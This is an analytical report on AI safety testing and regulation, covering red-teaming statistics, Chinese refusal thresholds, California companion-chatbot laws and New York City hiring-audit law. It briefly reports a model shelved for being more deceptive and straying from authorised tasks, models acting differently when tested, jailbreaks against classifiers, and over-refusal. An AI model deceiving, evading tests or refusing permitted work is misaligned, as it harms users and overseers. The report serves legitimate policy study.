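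Rare faults are therefore easy to miss. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials, and one that appears once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance. This may not matter much if the fault is a rude answer, but a single failure that produces usable instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster.

Even the 0.3% figure assumes that the trials are independent and that the scorer recognises every failure. But testers often reuse an idea in many slightly different forms. If 1,000 prompts were variations on 50 ideas, and variations on the same idea always gave the same result, the bound would be nearly 6%. Even if the trials were independent, a scorer who noticed only half of the failures would raise the bound to 0.6%.

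The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose all the testers write in English, but 5% of users write in a language in which the model fails one time in five. The model would fail in at least 1% of all uses, yet it could pass every English trial, no matter how many were run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, also warns that models may behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested.

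The failure rate in everyday use may also be far below the bound, because red teams try much harder than most customers to make a model fail. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about skilled attackers, who do not choose prompts at random and need only one that works.

### Finding faults and certifying safety

Testing before release can still prevent harm. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests had found. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's decision is strong evidence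 against dismissing such testing as theatre.

The decision also depended on a standard that OpenAI had set for itself. None of the four main legal texts contains a pass mark. A company under more commercial pressure might have released the model with a warning after seeing the same results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can infer that the company considered it good enough, but not how many faults its testers missed.

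Red-teaming can give developers reproducible failures to fix, but a clean result covers only the attacks the testers tried. Article 55 is mostly consistent with this limit, because it requires adversarial testing to identify and reduce risks and does not treat a clean test as proof of safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They would need other evidence for that, such as how well the company protects its models from theft and how quickly it responds to incidents after release.

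Legislators could make the published results much more useful without setting a pass mark. California and New York already require summaries, and could require them to state the threat tested, the testers' expertise and access, the hours they spent, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the results of any retest. Unlike a statement that testing "raised no significant concerns", a report of no failures in 1,000 attempts by six specialists, working for three weeks on a model without filters, would let readers calculate an upper bound on the failure rate and question the assumptions behind it.

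## Content filters for chatbots in China and California

Unlike the main laws on red-teaming, China's safety standard for generative AI sets a pass mark. A chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of prohibited questions and at most 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It requires operators to have a protocol against suicide-related content but does not specify how often the protocol must work.

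### How filters work

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains a word on a forbidden list. It is fast and takes little computing power, and an inspector can read the list, but the software ignores context. A list that includes "kill" will block a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, but miss a teenager's message that says "everyone would be better off without me."

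Trained refusals are built into the chatbot's model. Developers train the model on prohibited requests paired with refusals, and on similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns to use context and can handle wording that was not in its training examples. But training makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them, so a model may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another.

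A classifier is a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be prohibited. An input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot replies. An output classifier checks the reply, sometimes while the chatbot is still writing it, and can cut it off. The operator chooses the score at which the software blocks a text.

Companies often combine these methods. If an input classifier, the model's training and an output classifier each independently stopped 90% of prohibited requests, one in 1,000 would get past all three. But disguising a request to get it past one layer often helps it get past the next. If all three missed the same requests, one in ten would get through.

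### China's two thresholds

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It followed a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which also included a keyword library and a bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse, as CSET's translation shows. The "T" marks the new standard as recommended, but Chinese authorities can still use it when they register and test public chatbots, so companies have good reason to comply. CSET considers it unclear how far the stricter requirements can be enforced, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

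| Measure | Level | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Reference appendix |
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | At least 90% of a sample | Main text |
| Refusal of prohibited questions | At least 95% of 300 or more | Reference appendix |
| Refusal of acceptable questions | At most 5% of 300 or more | Reference appendix |

The 95% and 5% figures are less well supported than the 90% figure. The main text requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others, but it gives no rate for either. The appendix allows up to 15 failures in a sample of 300 prohibited questions.

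The two rates are much more useful together, because a chatbot could meet the 95% floor by refusing everything or the 5% ceiling by answering everything. Suppose a classifier gives acceptable questions an average score of 0 and prohibited ones an average of 3, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Blocking everything above 1.36 catches 95% of prohibited questions but also blocks about 9% of acceptable ones. Raising the cut-off to 1.64 reduces wrongful blocking to 5% but catches only 91% of prohibited questions.

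This classifier can't meet both thresholds at any cut-off. The operator needs a classifier whose average scores for prohibited and permitted questions are at least 3.29 standard deviations apart. At that separation, raising the share of prohibited questions caught from 95% to 99% would still increase the share of permitted questions blocked from 5% to about 17%. If lawmakers ask only for fewer harmful answers, they may get chatbots that refuse to discuss medicine or history.

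The Chinese drafters seem to have foreseen that a company could avoid political trouble by having its chatbot refuse every question about politics. They limited how often a chatbot may refuse acceptable questions, and the bank of those questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health.

A bigger problem is that the 95% rule reveals little about suicide, the harm that concerned California's legislators. The bank of prohibited questions must cover 17 risks, eight of which concern "socialist core values" and nine discrimination. The first on the list is incitement to subvert state power, so a high score partly reflects how well a chatbot censors. Suicide is not among the 17. It would presumably fall under a separate heading, danger to a person's physical or mental health, for which the standard requires at least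 20 questions in its general test bank.

Companies also build their own question banks. The standard requires at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, lists the subjects they must cover and requires monthly updates, but it does not specify how difficult the questions must be. A company could reach the required 95% refusal rate with blunt questions that almost any modern chatbot would refuse.

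China has since added rules aimed more directly at companion chatbots. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, in response to risks such as emotional dependency. According to China Daily (2026), the measures ban content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

### Twenty tries against a 95% filter

A filter that stops 95% of prohibited requests meets China's minimum requirement. If someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to stop 99.74% of prohibited requests.

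Real tries are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower than 64%. If a filter always stops the same 95 of 100 prohibited questions and never stops the other five, someone who repeats one of the 95 word for word will fail every time. A person who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance than 64%. Once someone has found an approach that works on many questions, others can copy it and may succeed on their first try.

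The Chinese standard partly addresses repeated attempts. Services must detect prohibited inputs and warn users that repeatedly submitting them may lead to suspension. The standard lets each company decide how many attempts to allow. If a service suspended users after three blocked requests, the chance of a success before suspension would be about 14%, again assuming that attempts are independent. Requests that the filter misses do not count towards suspension.

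Suspending users would be a poor response to many of the conversations SB 243 covers. A person who keeps writing about suicide may be in danger, and locking them out could make things worse.

### California's protocol

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of it. These duties have applied since 1 January 2026.

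SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. It does not require operators to find out which users are minors.

*Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 243 as requiring protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation. The statute uses that wording only in its reporting rules. But an operator must recognise a crisis before it can refer the person to a hotline, so the law depends on detection but sets no standard for it.

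From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will not show what share of users in danger a company recognised, or whether any referrals went to people who were not in danger, such as novelists and students. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits. Legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a floor analysis for the California Legislature.

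California also considered a much stricter bill in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Every known filter fails sometimes, so a strict reading would have kept almost all companion chatbots from children. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI.

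On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws amending SB 243, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, makes the larger changes. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

The text published by CalMatters (2026) still sets no accuracy level, but it requires much more evidence than SB 243 did. Before releasing a new chatbot that children may use, an operator must evaluate the risks to them and describe its methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. Large operators must also commission independent audits, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already available by then. Auditors must describe the tests the operator ran on its safeguards.

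SB 1119 also includes rules for when filters fail. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Operators must also accept incident reports from outsiders. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. SB 1119 is much further from treating filters as solved than SB 243, which came close even though it also let injured users sue.

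SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, which probably excludes most firms that specialise in companion chatbots. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). As worded, it appears to repeal the existing protections for known minors six months before their replacements apply.

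### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

Suicide-related content is harder to filter than weapons instructions. A chatbot should usually refuse someone who wants to build a chemical weapon. But a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and a crisis line number, and a nurse may need a factual answer about suicide risk.

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, by how easily someone could use the answer to harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 responses.

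None of the three chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level of risk. One level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT and Claude always answered questions at the lowest level, but Gemini often refused to give even basic statistics. The two Chinese thresholds involve the same trade-off, and none of the three chatbots did well at both withholding risky answers and giving harmless ones. These models are now old, so the rates are poor evidence about current products. The researchers also asked single questions, whereas people in distress may talk for hours.

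Companion chatbots may do considerably worse than general assistants. Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on simulated teenage emergencies, including suicidal thoughts, in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. General assistants responded appropriately in about 83% of cases and companions in about 22%. If that difference persists, many of the weakest products will avoid audits under SB 1119's revenue exemption.

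Later that year, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the desired behaviour. It also reported that the clinicians it asked to judge responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

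That disagreement is a good argument against copying China's 95% rule for suicide, because a legislature cannot sensibly require 95% correct answers where experts disagree about a quarter of them. It could still set a standard for the clearest cases, such as never giving instructions for suicide to a user who has just expressed an intention to die. For the rest, it could require companies to publish their results on a shared set of conversations that clinicians have rated.

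### When the conversation goes on

SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, his parents alleged that the company's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

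If both figures are right, the software recognised many of the messages and the chatbot made many referrals, so detection was not the main failure. The operator would include those referrals in the total in its annual report under SB 243, and nothing in the report would show that they had not worked.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its safeguards. They worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, a chatbot might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the company's rules after many more messages.

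Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards do not weaken. If a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply at each opportunity, and each reply is independent, it will give at least one in 26% of conversations with 300 opportunities. A test of the same chatbot on single questions would show a success rate of 99.9%. OpenAI later reported that the updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

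California's legislators evidently knew that a chatbot's safety measures can degrade over long conversations. By default, SB 1119 limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. An operator may turn this memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17 only if it has effective controls against "degradation" of its safety measures, which could include limits on the number of turns in a conversation.

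These limits address time better than conversation length. For users aged 16 and over, the law does not count a stored conversation as memory if the user can choose to continue it and the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could therefore return to the same conversation every day for weeks without triggering the specific controls on memory. The general duty to take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm would still apply. Evaluators could test the effect of conversation length by reporting failure rates at 10, 100 and 1,000 turns.

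### Working out who is a minor

Protections just for minors work only if the operator knows which users are minors. Under SB 1119, operators can either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone.

Eichen and Leong explain that app operators will mostly rely on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age at account setup. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. The bracket will be wrong if the age entered at setup is wrong, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet may appear to be an adult. For websites, proposed state regulations would allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own declaration. A teenager could therefore face a much stricter check in a browser than in an app.

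Facial age estimation is weakest near the legal limit. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the most accurate software was wrong by an average of about 3.1 years on one large set of photographs. If errors followed a bell curve with that average error at every age, the software would classify about 45% of people aged 17 and a half as adults and about 35% of people aged 19 and a half as minors. Raising the cut-off to 25 would let through fewer than 3% of the 17-and-a-half-year-olds but would send most people in their early twenties to a second check. Newer software may do better, but raising its cut-off to admit fewer minors will still stop more adults.

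In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing software in ChatGPT that predicts a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is active. If the signals are inconclusive, ChatGPT applies the settings for minors, and an adult can restore full access by verifying their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one stage classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, even safeguards that worked 95% of the time would protect only about 84% of minors (0.88 × 0.95).

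Applying the protections to everyone avoids these errors, but adults would then face time limits and restrictions meant for children. The crisis safeguards are the exception because adults can also be at risk of suicide, and SB 243's protocol rightly covers users of every age.

### Stronger filters and a paused release

The best evidence that filters can improve comes from Anthropic's work on filtering content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues listed permitted and prohibited kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on them to screen inputs and outputs. Experts attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours and found no general way past it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

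The researchers then built a less restrictive version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The system blocked 95.6% of the attacks, which would narrowly meet a 95% rule on a much harder test than the Chinese standard requires. It still failed in a week-long public challenge in February 2025, when 339 people tried to make the protected model answer eight prohibited questions. Four of them got it to answer all eight, one of them with a single general approach. The participants held about 300,000 conversations, so the success rate per conversation was tiny, but an attacker who has a general approach needs only one conversation.

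*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor. A first check that needs little computation reads signals from inside the model and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which considers the question and answer together. The system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to the computation required. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness and no general way past the system. For these subjects, Anthropic greatly reduced the trade-off between missed harm and wrongful blocking with a better filter.

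Other evidence is mixed. When the UK AI Security Institute timed attacks on two models, experts took minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards and hours to defeat the newer one's. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a paper by researchers at the institute, reports that an automated attack found general ways past Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers flagged many of the attack's requests before it succeeded, so the paper recommends watching for patterns across many requests. China's suspension rule rests on the same idea, although an attacker could spread the flagged requests across several accounts.

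Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is consistent with the progress since 2025, because the harm from one successful attack grows with the model's abilities. If a new model made each success ten times as harmful, and a better filter allowed only a fifth as many successes, the expected harm would still double. A fixed 95% threshold is the same for a simple chatbot as for a model that could help someone design a weapon, so it does not reflect this difference in harm.

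## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish the results. Unlike China's chatbot standard, the law sets no pass mark, so employers may keep using the software however bad the results are. Early press coverage made the law sound much stricter. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites a 2023 news report that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

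### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, but only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A tool is therefore covered if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each, but the same tool is probably not covered if the employer gives all three equal weight.

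The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

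Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer much more.

Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and Hispanic men. Auditors do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit could have missed the bias in the first algorithmic hiring case that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled. In that 2023 settlement, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

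If an audit reveals a large disparity, the law does not require the employer to do anything about it. Other city, state and federal laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A (50%) and 36 of 90 from group B (40%), group B's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.80.

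That figure is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not use the rule, and the EEOC has said that it is not a legal test of discrimination. If the tool had selected two fewer people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.76, which might have raised legal concerns for an employer.

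Two people is well within what chance could produce. If *p* is a group's selection rate and *s* is the number of people selected from it, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *p*_A)/*s*_A + (1 − *p*_B)/*s*_B]).

In the example, *k* is 1.31 and the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.05. The results are consistent with a tool that seriously disadvantages group B or one that slightly favours it. Ten times as many applicants would narrow the interval to between 0.73 and 0.87, which still includes 0.80. The department does not require results to be statistically significant.

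The number of groups makes the problem worse. The city's sample audit has 14 combinations of sex and race. If each group had 20 applicants and the tool selected each applicant with 50% probability, the group with the most selections would typically have about 14. A group with the expected ten selections would then have an impact ratio of 0.71, even though the tool favored no group.

In another of the city's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, so their ratio is 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but this group makes up 2.4%, so it can't be left out. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a precise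 estimate. The summary must still give the omitted group's numbers and the reason for leaving it out, so a reader could work out the ratio.

The four-fifths rule can be too lenient in large audits. If a tool selected 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,100 of 10,000 from another, the ratio of the selection rates would be 0.82, above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But 900 fewer people from the second group would have advanced, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

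### What a published ratio can hide

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 60 people whose group was unknown. If all of them belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 36 of 150, and its ratio would fall to 0.48. If the tool selected them all instead, group B would have the highest selection rate.

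Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate bounds for the audits they could find. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. Under the worst assumption, that all applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The city bars auditors from filling the gaps with software that guesses people's race or sex, but auditors could publish the selection rate for the unknown group, which would narrow the bounds.

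Pooled data can hide a disparity at a single employer. Suppose two employers use the same tool. The larger one selects 400 of 800 applicants from each group. The smaller one selects 50 of 100 from group A but only 25 of 100 from group B, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.50. Together they select 450 of 900 from group A and 425 of 900 from group B, and the ratio is 0.94. The smaller employer may publish the 0.94 as long as it gave its own data to the auditor. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on the pooled audit without contributing any data. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs.

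Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at neither employer. For example, one employer might select 60% of applicants from each group, and another 20%. If 900 people in group A apply to the first employer and 100 to the second, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled selection rates are 56% for group A and 24% for group B, a ratio of 0.43.

For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the shares of each group that score above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The ratio of group B's share above the median to group A's is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of their interview rates is about 0.66. The audit would look reassuring even though the tool put group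 B at a clear disadvantage in getting interviews.

### Why a missing report does not prove a violation

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

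The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers for which it found no report were breaking the law. Some may not use such software, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have posted their reports somewhere obscure, or sent their notices by email. Others may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. The compliance rate would be 100% if only 14 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but 10% if 140 did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

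Some employers are probably hiding bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors sell a remedy for bias, so they have a reason to say bias is common, but they have also seen results that nobody else has. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

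Selective publication would distort the public record. Suppose that half of 100 tools have an impact ratio below 0.8, and that employers publish half of the good audits but only a tenth of the bad ones. The public would see 25 good results and five bad ones, and might conclude that a sixth of the tools fell below 0.8 when half of them did.

### The Comptroller's findings and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 had published an audit, so the figures don't cover employers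 that published none.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

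By September 2024 the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is poor evidence that employers were complying, because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them, let alone whether it needed an audit.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or investigate all the possible violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the second reason is unconvincing because the department had done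 so little to look for violations.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, although many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department now has less reason to wait for complaints, but more staff and another study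 will not improve an audit that measures the wrong thing.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

Wright and colleagues had found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results are closer than they appear, because a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If every audit contained 20 independent ratios, each with a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, more than a third of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8. The later study also covered many more audits.

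The low ratios are hard to interpret. All came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where some groups are tiny, and none from comparisons of men and women overall, where the groups are usually large. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance explained many of them. Auditors could have helped readers judge the role of chance by publishing confidence intervals.

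About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The law permits this when there are too few real records, and the department sets no requirements for test data. One auditor produced the scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treated real people. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, as the law requires.

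Companies advertised the results despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

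### When measures of fairness conflict

Even a perfect audit would have to use some definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. If a tool selected every qualified applicant and no one else, group B's impact ratio would be 0.60. To raise it to 0.80, the employer would have to select ten unqualified people from group B or reject some qualified people from group A.

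Real tools make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Imagine a tool that selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in two groups of 100. It selects 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 38 from group B, of whom 24 are qualified. The error rates are equal, but 80% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with only 63% from group B. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups differ in their share of qualified people, no adjustment can equalize both the error rates and the reliability of a selection. The impact ratio, 0.76 here, compares only the groups' selection rates, so it does not show whether the tool chose qualified people.

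These grounds do not excuse every low ratio. Employers often use past managers' ratings to judge who is qualified, and those ratings may reflect discrimination. If managers underrated people in group B, the apparently flawless tool would reproduce their bias. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate how the employer defines a good candidate.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Employers do need to know this, but Local Law 144 does not require auditors to find out. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for finding good employees, yet in a large enough audit its impact ratios would be close to 1.

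### Whether an audit predicts later bias

Audits describe applicants the system has already processed. The next year's applicants may differ, the vendor may update the software, or the employer may raise its cut-off score. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits over time but found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change in a ratio reflected a change in the tool. The published record therefore cannot show whether a good ratio one year predicts fair treatment the next.

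Researchers can test a tool more directly by giving it CVs that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from the name. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this with three language models that match CVs to job descriptions, and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction. The language models they tested showed little bias in simple tests when told not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. So the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, and a simple test can miss bias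 that appears once an employer adds its own instructions. This is a serious problem for pooled audits, because two employers can use the same model with very different instructions.

Paired CVs can detect a direct reaction to a name, but not a rule that applies to everyone but excludes more people from one group, such as a preference for graduates of certain universities. An impact ratio could reveal the effect of such a rule. An auditor who used both methods, with the employer's own instructions and cut-off, would learn much more than Local Law 144 requires.

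### The case for keeping records

The best defence of the law is that it creates evidence. Before 2023, an applicant who suspected a hiring tool of discrimination had almost no way to learn how it treated different groups. Employers must now publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so anyone can calculate the sampling error that the auditor left out. The Comptroller could check the department's work only because 32 companies had posted their audits and researchers had found them. Regulators and people who sue employers can use the same records.

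Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think the law's main benefit may come from making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That would reduce bias from software but not necessarily discrimination overall. Human reviewers can also be biased, and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

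Employers also have a reason to withhold the records, because they can be used as evidence. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and risk a lawsuit, or withhold it and risk a modest fine from an agency that has rarely checked. The law is therefore likely to produce the least evidence about the worst tools. Requiring every audit to be filed with the city, as Gerchick and colleagues propose, would make it easier to see who had stopped reporting and would prevent employers from replacing an old result without notice. But it would not reach employers that decide the law does not cover them, unless the city also defined covered tools by what they do rather than by how much weight employers say they give them.

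### What other states chose

Other states have addressed hiring software without copying New York's audit. Illinois already had a law on video interviews and went further by amending its Human Rights Act, with effect from January 2026. The amendments require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it to discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its tool discriminates against applicants, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only a failure to audit, publish or notify.

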